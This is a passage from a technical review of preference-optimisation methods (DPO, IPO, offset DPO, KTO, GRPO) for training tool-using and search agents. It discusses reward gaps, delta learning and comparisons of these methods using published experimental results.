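The Bradley-Terry model gives the size of a reward gap a definite meaning, as a rate of agreement among judges:

| Reward gap | Share of judgements for the better output | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |
| Infinite | 100% | – |

The reward gap implied by preference data reflects how consistently people prefer one output to the other, not how much the difference matters. Almost everyone would rather pay 240 euros than 241 for the same seat, so the implied gap is large even though the difference is only one euro. People may split evenly over whether an agent should book a risky connection, which implies a gap near zero, even though a missed connection could ruin the trip.

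The same problem affects labels that come from outcomes. With *Davinci-Tool*'s single continuations, if action A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, the odds of a correct label are 1.5 to 1, which implies a reward gap of $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. If A succeeds 99% of the time and B 95%, the odds are 5.2 to 1 and the reward gap is 1.65. The second reward gap is about four times the first, although the success rates differ by 4 percentage points instead of 10.

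When one output always wins, no finite reward gap fits the preferences. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if judges prefer $y$ to $y'$ every time, the optimal model under DPO gives $y'$ a probability of zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. Raising $\beta$ to keep the model close to the reference changes the course of training but not this optimum.

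This can happen even when preferences aren't unanimous. If judges prefer one output 80% of the time, three independent judges will all choose it 51% of the time, making the data look unanimous. Most tool-call datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous on its own. The model can still learn moderate preferences if similar pairs have conflicting labels, but labels from a program that checks dates never conflict in this way.

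Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the older procedure, which trains a separate reward model, is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection. In practice, training stops long before any probability reaches zero, and early stopping is one of the remedies they mention.

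### A finite target, and a margin to exceed

Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the model a target to hit. Write $h$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, $\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)$, before multiplying by $\beta$. Up to a constant factor, the IPO loss for one pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. In the introduction's example, $h$ was 0.7. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the target is 5, and IPO would keep separating the calls. With $\tau$ at 1 the target is 0.5, so IPO would pull them slightly back together.

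Suppose there are only two possible outputs, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and one always wins. IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 0.62 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.993 when it is 0.1, while DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained a small model with three actions on one comparison of each pair. DPO put all the probability on the winning action at every regularisation strength they tried, but IPO didn't when regularisation was strong. These are toy problems without a language model, so they confirm the theory but don't show that IPO trains better agents.

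SimPO, the chat method from which DiaTool-DPO took its target margin, changes the loss in another way. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* lists it among the losses that use no reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token and subtracts a constant $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

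Without a reference model, the margin is positive only when the model gives the chosen output a higher average log-probability per token. In the example above, where the wrong date is still more probable, the pair would count as wrongly ranked under SimPO if the two calls have the same number of tokens.

$\gamma$ is a margin to exceed, not an exact target like IPO's, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past it. The table shows how strongly each of three losses pushes the outputs in a pair apart, as a percentage of its push at the start of training. $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1, and the middle loss is DPO with a target margin of 2.

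| $h$ | Growth in the odds of the chosen output | DPO | DPO, target margin 2 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 12-fold | 88% | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | 148-fold | 76% | 93% | 0% |
| 10 | 22,000-fold | 54% | 83% | −100% |
| 20 | 485-million-fold | 24% | 57% | −300% |

A target margin therefore keeps pairs useful for longer but makes the lack of a stopping point worse. In DiaTool-DPO's one experiment with a margin, it helped slot-filling only when combined with length correction. IPO has a stopping point, but it is the same for every pair. If a model separates a call from a refusal more easily than one date from another, IPO will hold back the easy pair once its gap passes the target. Neither method accounts for how bad the rejected output is.

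### Margins that follow the score

Amini and colleagues replace the constant with an offset that depends on the pair. Their method, offset DPO, subtracts

$$\alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w)-\text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

from the implicit reward margin, where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They mostly use the logarithm with $\alpha$ at 1. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so for scores between 0 and 1 the offset never raises the bar above that of ordinary DPO. It lowers the bar for pairs with similar scores. For a score gap $g$, the weight at the start of training, leaving out the factor $\beta$, is

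$$\sigma(\log g) = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

Ordinary DPO gives every pair a starting weight of 0.50. With offset DPO, the two flight pairs get different weights, and which one gets more depends on which gap supplies the offset:

| Rejected output | Score gap | Weight from score gap | Outcome gap (invented) | Weight from outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and month swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
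| No call | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With TOUMAII's scores, offset DPO would give the least weight to the most harmful mistake. Using gaps in outcomes instead would give that mistake the most weight, but a developer would have to estimate those gaps from repeated runs.

Amini and colleagues' best results come from tasks where this conflict doesn't arise. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier both to score the pairs and to judge the results, so the score gap was the outcome gap by definition. They trained many models with each method and looked for the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and closeness to the original model. Offset DPO produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs and 66% of them with 7,500. In a similar experiment on toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, it cut toxicity almost by half, while ordinary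 DPO barely reduced it.

The advantage was smaller for summaries of Reddit posts, where people had supplied the scores and GPT-4 judged the results. In direct comparisons on 100 posts, offset DPO won between 48% and 62% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature, and averaged 54% across five temperatures. Tool calls scored against a reference probably resemble this case more than the film reviews, because the score is only a proxy for success.

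Reward-aware preference optimisation, which NVIDIA used for When2Call, sets a target for the margin based on the score gap $g$. Its usual form compares two probabilities, $\sigma(\eta g)$ and $\sigma(\text{margin})$, and the loss is lowest when the margin equals $\eta g$. As in IPO, training reduces a margin that exceeds its target, but here each pair has its own target.

The scale $\eta$ strongly affects the target. With $\eta$ at 1, the target for the swapped date is 0.17, which is equivalent to training with DPO on data where judges prefer the right date only 54% of the time. With $\eta$ at 10, the figure is 85%. No judge would hesitate over the date, so neither percentage describes real disagreement. The developer is using a preference probability to represent how much a mistake matters, which is reasonable only if the scores measure that.

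### The case for near misses

Training on a pair can help an agent only if the model might produce the rejected output. If a model omits a necessary call with a probability of 0.0001 and training lowers this to 0.00000001, $h$ grows by 9.2, but at most one attempt in 10,000 changes. If the same model writes the wrong date with a probability of 0.4, halving that probability adds only 0.7 to $h$ but changes one attempt in five. DPO can therefore reduce its loss considerably on pairs with a wide score gap while barely changing the agent's behaviour on those requests.

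Lowering an improbable output can still have side effects elsewhere, as Granite's trouble with declining after training on TOUMAII suggests.

This argument concerns the model's probabilities, which don't always follow the score gap. For example, a call with an airport code that is wrong by one token scores close to the correct call, even if the model would almost never write it. TTPA and Agentic-DPO both choose rejected calls by their probability, so they target the model's likely mistakes more directly than a rule that selects small score gaps would.

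Near misses can make likelihood displacement worse because the two calls are similar, and their labels are more often doubtful, as with "USD" and "usd". The swapped date's label is not in doubt, because its outcome gap is wide even though its score gap is narrow.

The most promising pairs would therefore contain a likely mistake, differ little in text and differ greatly in outcome. The best support for looking for a large difference in outcome comes from Li, Zeng and colleagues' web-research agent, which learned more from the few pairs with a confirmed difference in outcome than from all the candidate pairs.

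### Discarding ties

A simpler approach is to drop pairs with no gap. Mattioli, Turri and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *RaTA-Tool*, where they trained a model to find the right tool for a request that may include an image or a recording. The model writes a structured description of the task's input, process and output. A separate embedding model then ranks the available tools by how well their descriptions match.

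For each training request, the researchers generated five descriptions and checked where each one placed the correct tool in the ranking. The description that placed it highest became the chosen output, and one of the other four, picked at random, became the rejected output. The researchers dropped requests where all five gave the same rank, which left 2,981 training pairs.

The filter doesn't remove every tie. If the five ranks are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, the request stays in the data, but three of the four possible rejected descriptions tie with the chosen one, so the pair has a 75% chance of getting an arbitrary label.

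The size of a gap in rank is also a poor guide to its importance. RaTA-Tool uses only the top-ranked tool, so moving the correct tool from second place to first corrects the agent's choice. Moving it from 40th to second is a much larger change in rank, but the agent still uses the wrong tool.

DPO raised accuracy over all test requests from 68.3% to 68.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 67.7% to 69.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model. With 4,343 requests, the first gain is too small to distinguish from chance, and the second is weak evidence that DPO helps. Mattioli and colleagues didn't train on data with the ties left in, so the effect of removing them is unknown.

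The agentic ToolRM also balanced gap sizes when selecting pairs, but it favoured complex calls at the same time, so the better judge it produced doesn't show that the balancing helped.

### Delta learning and the case for wide gaps

Geng and colleagues make the strongest case for a substantial gap. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two outputs, even if both are worse than what it can already produce.

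One experiment used Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had completed SFT. For each prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response, and nobody checked which was better. Training with DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of grading by GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0.

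Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets to study the size of the gap, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model's response was always the chosen one. GPT-4o graded samples of each Qwen model's responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance rose with the average difference in grade up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the trained model worse than it was before DPO. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. Training on them lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model was learning to avoid behaviour better than its own.

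This doesn't show that a wide gap within each pair helps. The 0.55 is a difference between two averages, and it could come from a moderate gap in every pair or from large gaps in a few. When two models are close in quality, the smaller one writes the better response more often, so labelling by model size produces more wrong labels. For the successful pairing of the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time. Relabelling with GPT-4o's preferences gave an average of 62.9, about the same as before, but that dataset was already on the plateau. Relabelling a dataset with a narrow average gap would help separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of small differences.

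Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for simple classifiers. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends on $\alpha$, the cosine of its angle to the correct vector. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's gives a useful signal of

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

where the subscripts stand for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. Teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 are right about 67% and 60% of the time. A student with a cosine of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, but the signal is still positive, at 0.072. The student improves if the teachers' errors don't reinforce its own, which is likely in high dimensions, and if training stops before it absorbs too many of those errors. The result explains how weak pairs can help, though a language model is far more complicated.

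Larger projects have since used the idea. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 used delta-learning pairs and also widened the gaps in their other data. They included weak models among the candidates and chose the worst response as the rejected output. Geng and Lambert also describe a bias in response length that seemed to make the model hallucinate more, even though it did better on hallucination tests.

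### Search agents trained on weak pairs

None of those benchmarks tests tool calls. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied delta learning to agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Two models from the same family attempted about 8,000 questions, and the larger model's attempt became the chosen output. The researchers removed chosen attempts that had formatting errors but kept rejected attempts that had them.

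DPO reduced the share of the agent's outputs with correct formatting from 97% to 83%. Switching to ORPO, a preference loss with a built-in supervised fine-tuning term, brought the share back to 97%.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which was better than all the models that supplied the pairs. The first gap is the difference in correct answers between the chosen and rejected attempts. The second is the difference between the two models' average scores on four question-answering benchmarks. The last column is the student's gain in average F1 score over seven benchmarks, from a starting score of 50.7.

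| Source of the pairs | Gap on training questions | Gap on benchmarks | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B over 3B | 16.3 | 7.6 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 1.7B | 15.0 | 6.8 | +2.2 |
| AceSearcher, 7B over 3B | 14.4 | 7.7 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B over 1B | 13.8 | 9.0 | +0.2 |

A wider gap goes with a larger gain when the gap is measured on the training questions, and the order is the same for a second student model. But when the gap is measured on the benchmarks, the widest gap goes with the smallest gain. The first measure is closer to the data the student saw, but the four gaps differ by less than 3 points and the model families differ in many other ways. For example, Search-R1 and AceSearcher were trained specifically for search. The larger Llama model was also the weakest of the four models that supplied chosen attempts, which could explain its small effect.

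Most of these pairs can't be separated by outcome. In the Search-R1 data, only the chosen attempt was correct in about 19% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 2.5%. In the other 79%, both attempts had the same result, usually a wrong answer. *Davinci-Tool* would discard these pairs. They may still be useful for training, since one failed attempt can search more sensibly than another, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this by training only on the pairs with different outcomes.

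The size of a gap does not capture the direction in which training changes an agent's behaviour. The Search-R1 and Qwen3 pairs had similar gaps but pushed Qwen3-8B in opposite directions. Before training, the model verified information in 57% of attempts and adapted its searches in 24%. Training on the Search-R1 pairs changed these figures to 5% and 89%, while training on the Qwen3 pairs changed them to 76% and 15%. Combining the two trained models gave 61% for verification and 57% for adapting searches, along with a higher F1 score than either model had alone.

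A gap can also reflect a difference that doesn't help the student. Training on pairs from two ZeroSearch models, which learned to search with a simulated search engine, lowered the student's score on one benchmark by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two models had adapted to simulations of different difficulty, so the larger one wasn't simply a better version of the smaller. But the drop is small, and on the same benchmark their combined models' scores varied by about 3 points between training runs.

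### How to isolate the size of the gap

None of ToolPrefer-LLaMA, DiaTool-DPO, TTPA, TOUMAII, Agentic-DPO and Davinci-Tool varied only the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues changed the model family along with the gap, and Geng and colleagues changed the quality of the chosen or rejected responses.

TOUMAII contains most of what a cleaner test would need. The same chosen call can appear with several rejected outputs, such as a call with one wrong value, a call to the wrong function and a reply without a call. A researcher could select states that have all three kinds, train a separate copy of a model on each kind, and keep the states, chosen calls and number of pairs the same for every copy. Any difference in the results would then come from the rejected outputs.

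This test would still need two more measurements. The model in training is probably more likely to produce the wrong value than either of the other two mistakes, so the researcher would have to record each output's probability to separate its effect from that of the score gap. The researcher would also have to run the calls in a simulated environment to see which small score gaps come with large differences in outcome and which come with none.

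## Preference pairs compared with imitation and online reinforcement learning

A program that can rank two tool calls can usually score a single call. If it can detect that a search for 3 April matches the user's request and a search for 4 March doesn't, a developer could reward the right date directly with GRPO, or use SFT to train only on correct searches. Preference pairs are therefore worth using only if the agent learns more from them than from imitation, or nearly as much as from online reinforcement learning with fewer resources.

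### SFT and GRPO on the same calls

In September 2026, Laskar and colleagues published a controlled comparison of SFT and GRPO on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on three public collections of tool calls (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and on a mixture of all three, then tested it on held-out requests from each collection. They also tried SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. They counted an answer as correct only if it reproduced every reference call. GRPO's reward gave partial credit, with 0.2 for the format, 0.3 for the tool names and 0.5 for the arguments.

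When the training and test requests came from the same dataset, SFT did best in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in two and the combination in one. When they came from different datasets, GRPO did best in 29 of 54 settings, SFT in 19 and the combination in six. GRPO's average lead over SFT in those 54 settings was less than one point.

However, 18 of the 54 settings used the mixture for training, which includes examples from the collection in the test. Without them, GRPO alone had the top score in 25 of 36 settings, and its average lead over SFT was 1.4 points. The average also hides large swings in both directions, as these accuracy scores (in per cent) show:

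| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Glaive | xLAM | 68.1 | 43.5 | 72.8 |
| 4B | ToolACE | xLAM | 76.6 | 75.5 | 41.4 |
| 14B | xLAM | ToolACE | 29.0 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| 32B | ToolACE | xLAM | 78.3 | 81.5 | 57.0 |

The big drops may have occurred because training made tool calls less likely. Every xLAM request needs a call, while most of the ToolACE and Glaive examples need none.

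SFT's lead on familiar data also depends on LoRA. When Laskar and colleagues updated all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model instead, SFT scored below GRPO on all three collections. On xLAM, full-weight SFT scored 80.4%, compared with 83.3% for GRPO and 88.0% for SFT with LoRA.

The study did not test DPO, so it can't show where preference training would rank. It does show that SFT with LoRA is a strong baseline when the test resembles the training data, so the lack of SFT controls for ToolPrefer-LLaMA, TTPA and TOUMAII matters more. GRPO's modest advantage on unfamiliar data might come from training on the model's own outputs. If so, DPO might have some of the same advantage when the rejected calls come from the model being trained, but this is a guess without a direct comparison.

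### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, came closer to such a comparison, using a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. To build the pairs, GPT-4o explored different ways of answering each question, branching at steps such as writing a search query or extracting evidence. The researchers valued each step by completing the attempt several times and averaging

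$$v \cdot \alpha^{n}$$

where $v$ measures how well the final answer matches the correct one, $n$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is a discount of at most 1. A step therefore scores highest if it tends to lead to a correct answer quickly. Comparing steps by these values produced 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions.

The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over five sets of questions.

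| Training | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0 |
| SFT on the preferred steps | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, same 5,000 questions | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 questions | 32.0 |
| Step-level DPO | 34.5 |

Imitating the preferred steps added 1.9 points, while DPO on the same pairs added 12.5. This is good evidence that learning from the rejected steps helps, at least when the agent has to decide what to search for next.

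The comparison with reinforcement learning is less even, because that agent learned only from whether its final answers were right, while the DPO agent also benefited from GPT-4o's exploration. With 5,000 questions, reinforcement learning left the agent slightly worse than before training, but with 10,000 it gained 10 points, so the smaller run may have ended before the agent had learned much. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on 90,000 questions, still scored below the DPO agent, at 32.8%. Zhang and colleagues also report that DPO needed fewer GPU hours, but their figures appear to leave out GPT-4o's exploration.

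*Agentic-DPO* (2026), the other study with a comparison on shared data, reports similar results for DPO and GRPO on customer-service tasks. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two methods, because each tested only one kind of task and built its preference pairs in only one way.

### How a group of attempts can act like a pair

GRPO and step-level DPO are more closely related than they appear. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows this with Tree-GRPO, a version of GRPO in which several attempts share their opening steps. The agent first makes a few independent attempts at a task. The program then picks random steps in those attempts and has the agent finish the task again from each one. Two initial attempts with two branches each give six attempts for about as much computation as four full ones, because a branch starts halfway through on average.

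Suppose that only two continuations are possible from some step. One succeeds and has a probability of $p$, and the other fails and has a probability of $1-p$. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is $p$. The successful continuation beats the average by $1-p$, and the agent samples it with probability $p$. The failed one falls short by $p$, and the agent samples it with probability $1-p$. The average update is therefore

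$$p(1-p)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{success}) - \nabla\log\pi(\text{failure})\big]$$

With $\beta$ at 1 and no reference model, the DPO update for the same two continuations is

$$(1-p)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{success}) - \nabla\log\pi(\text{failure})\big]$$

The two updates point in the same direction but have different weights. In practice, Tree-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step the derivation omits, and this changes its weight to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

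| Probability of success, $p$ | DPO | Tree-GRPO, as derived | Tree-GRPO, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The methods differ most in the first row. DPO makes its largest updates when the model would almost never produce the successful continuation, because the preference pair already contains it. An online method must first sample a successful continuation. At $p = 0.01$, six independent attempts include a success only about 6% of the time, and a group without a success gives GRPO no learning signal if every failure earns the same reward.

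The assumptions are so strong that they also erase the difference between DPO and SFT. When only two continuations exist, the DPO loss above simplifies to $-\log p$, which is the SFT loss for the successful one. A real agent has many possible continuations, so lowering the probability of one failed continuation doesn't necessarily raise the probability of the successful one. GRPO's comparison within the tree still resembles DPO when a fork has one successful branch and one failed branch, because it pushes the two branches in opposite directions with equal strength, whatever else the agent might have done.

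The experiments compare Tree-GRPO with ordinary GRPO, but not with DPO, on questions that require several searches. With the same training budget, Tree-GRPO raised the average score from 31.8 to 36.8 with Qwen2.5-3B and from 36.4 to 37.8 with Qwen2.5-7B. Tree-GRPO compares each attempt with others in its own tree and with attempts in all the trees. Training with only the comparison within each tree, the part that resembles DPO, collapsed at that budget but worked when each tree had more branches.

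Sharing steps also doesn't guarantee that an agent explores thoroughly. According to the Tree-GRPO paper, its agents learned to take an average of 3.0 actions per question, compared with 2.4 for ordinary GRPO. But *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that Tree-GRPO agents searched little in every setting it examined. In one of the original released runs, the best 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.82 searches per question on HotpotQA, whose questions typically combine facts from two articles.

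### KTO: good and bad outputs without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single outputs, each labelled good or bad. Write $\Delta(y)$ again for an output's change in log-probability since the reference model. With its default weights, the KTO loss is

$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y)-z_0)\big) \ \text{for a good output}, \qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\Delta(y))\big) \ \text{for a bad one}$$

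where $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. A good output therefore has to gain probability relative to that general movement, whereas DPO only requires it to do better than one particular rejected output.

KTO can use data that DPO has to discard. If an agent attempts a task eight times and fails every time, there is no chosen output to form a pair, but KTO can still learn from the failures. Logs from a deployed agent are often unpaired too, with one call per request and a record of whether it worked.

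Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) compared DPO and KTO on programming problems in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*. They sampled eight programs per problem, ran the tests, and kept at most one program that passed and one that failed. DPO needed both programs, while KTO could use either one alone. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on BigCodeBench Hard, one of the more difficult tests. The last column shows their own method, which adds a separate label for each function in a program.

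| Model | Untrained | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 148 tasks, so KTO never leads DPO by more than one task. On LiveCodeBench, another hard test, DPO did better with one model, KTO did better with another, and the two tied with the third. The study gives no reason to expect better results from KTO when pairs are available, so KTO's main attraction is that it doesn't need paired data.

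KTO can be sensitive to the weights it gives good and bad examples. When Nechnech and colleagues made failed programs count 2.5 times as much as successful ones, the 3-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7% to 4.9%. None of these tests involved tool calls, where the balance between good and bad examples could be very different.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Must the model produce new attempts during training? |
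|---|---|---|
| SFT | Good outputs | No |
| DPO | A better and a worse output for the same state | No |
| KTO | Outputs labelled good or bad | No |
| GRPO | Tasks and a way to score attempts | Yes |

GRPO needs no demonstrations, but it can reinforce only what the model already tries. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that agents trained with GRPO used a tool in only about 20% to 35% of attempts. If the share is 25%, one in ten groups of eight attempts will contain no tool call. The paper addresses this by sampling more attempts from the point of the tool call. A preference pair can instead include an action from a stronger model. However, GRPO can sometimes find a strategy that nobody has recorded, which is impossible with fixed pairs.

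Online training can also produce bad habits. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), about 70% of the dialogues in one GRPO setting contained an exact repeat of an earlier tool call. A reward for the final result may not discourage this, because a repeated lookup rarely changes whether the task succeeds. Once developers notice the habit, they can write preference pairs to correct it. In one ToolPreference pair, for example, the rejected option fetches the same Amazon product twice.

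GRPO doesn't always need working tools. Laskar and colleagues scored each response against a reference, without running any tools. Training is harder when the next decision depends on a tool's result. Their batches contained 256 requests with eight responses each, and the same settings with a real booking system could produce 2,048 bookings in one step.

Even harmless tool calls can be expensive. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter web-research agent with GRPO for 50 steps. The searches cost about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so the full run took roughly 17 to 25 hours. Bursts of searches could also hit the services' rate limits.

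They then switched to DPO and put its additional search cost at zero. But to make the 21,000 pairs, the SFT model had to attempt thousands of tasks several times each, presumably with the same search tools. It would be fairer to say that DPO has a one-time search cost, since later training runs can reuse the attempts. Only methods that never execute the rejected call, such as TOUMAII and Agentic-DPO, avoid that cost.

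DPO raised OffSeeker's scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. OffSeeker did better than WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and worse on three. Gains from reinforcement learning vary widely between projects. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult Chinese web searches, reinforcement learning raised one 30-billion-parameter agent's score by 15.8 points over its SFT version but lowered a 9-billion-parameter agent's score by 0.6 points. DPO raised OffSeeker's score on the same test by 2.4 points. The agents had different training data, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

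A GRPO reward can give partial credit to a nearly correct tool call and none to a useless one. Ordinary DPO uses only the ranking within each pair, so it doesn't distinguish a rejected call that was nearly correct from one that was useless. But the parts of a GRPO reward can interfere with each other. In the tool-call experiments in *RVPO* (2026), the larger reward for correct calls outweighed the smaller one for correct formatting, and formatting didn't start to improve until step 25.

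An attempt can also deserve credit for some of its turns and not others. *WEFT* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO on the same tasks and starting model, one that scored the whole attempt and one that scored each turn separately. Scoring each turn worked better on every benchmark at both model sizes. Step-level pairs give similarly detailed feedback without online training, if their labels are correct.

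The function labels in Nechnech and colleagues' study serve the same purpose. Replacing the functions that failed their own tests with correct ones repaired 74.9% of faulty programs, while replacing randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%. When a language model judged the functions instead of running the tests, it wrongly rejected almost half of the correct ones, and training on its labels gave worse results than training on labels from the tests.

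A fixed dataset records the mistakes of whichever model produced it, so its pairs become less useful as training corrects those mistakes. GRPO, by contrast, always trains on the current model's errors. Nechnech and colleagues tested a related problem by training DeepSeek-Coder on programs written by a Qwen model. With KTO, DeepSeek-Coder scored 11.2% on LiveCodeBench after training on the Qwen programs and 12.7% after training on its own, but the Qwen programs gave slightly better results on an easier test. Using another model's mistakes therefore seems to have had little effect here. Where the effect is larger, developers can sample new mistakes between training rounds, as Agentic-DPO does.

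### What developers can use now

OpenAI's fine-tuning platform is closed to new customers and will stop accepting jobs after 6 January 2027. Its DPO option covers three models from the GPT-4.1 family. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

Developers who can run their own training can also use *ToolBrain* (2025), an open framework for tool-using agents that offers both GRPO and DPO and can make pairs from scored runs. NVIDIA's *DPO with NeMo Customizer* describes a system in which the agent generates several candidate actions at each decision and a scoring function chosen by the developer rates them. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the default setting makes all three possible pairs, while another setting pairs only the best with the worst. Developers can also set a minimum score difference and a maximum number of pairs per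 decision.

That maximum can exclude important pairs, because the software keeps those with the largest score differences. With TOUMAII's scores, it would keep a pair with a missing call and might drop one with a wrong date, even if the wrong date does more harm. The default settings also omit the SFT term that Agentic-DPO needed to avoid losing accuracy.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA tested preference training as a way to stop the model from calling tools when none were available. The researchers took 2,000 maths and science problems, sampled 32 solutions to each from the model, and built about 50,000 pairs. When tools were available, the labels depended only on whether the answer was correct. When no tool was available, any solution that tried to call one was labelled as rejected.

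Training took only 50 steps and used at most 6,400 pairs. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, invented calls fell from 8.33% to 0.7% of responses, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. On a maths competition, invented calls fell from 1.25% to zero, and accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.6%. Yet NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had achieved comparable results. The report doesn't give the reinforcement learning scores alongside these, so it is hard to tell how close the two methods were. It also covers only one fairly small open model, and NVIDIA's choice is weak evidence of how Anthropic, Google or OpenAI train their strongest models to use tools.
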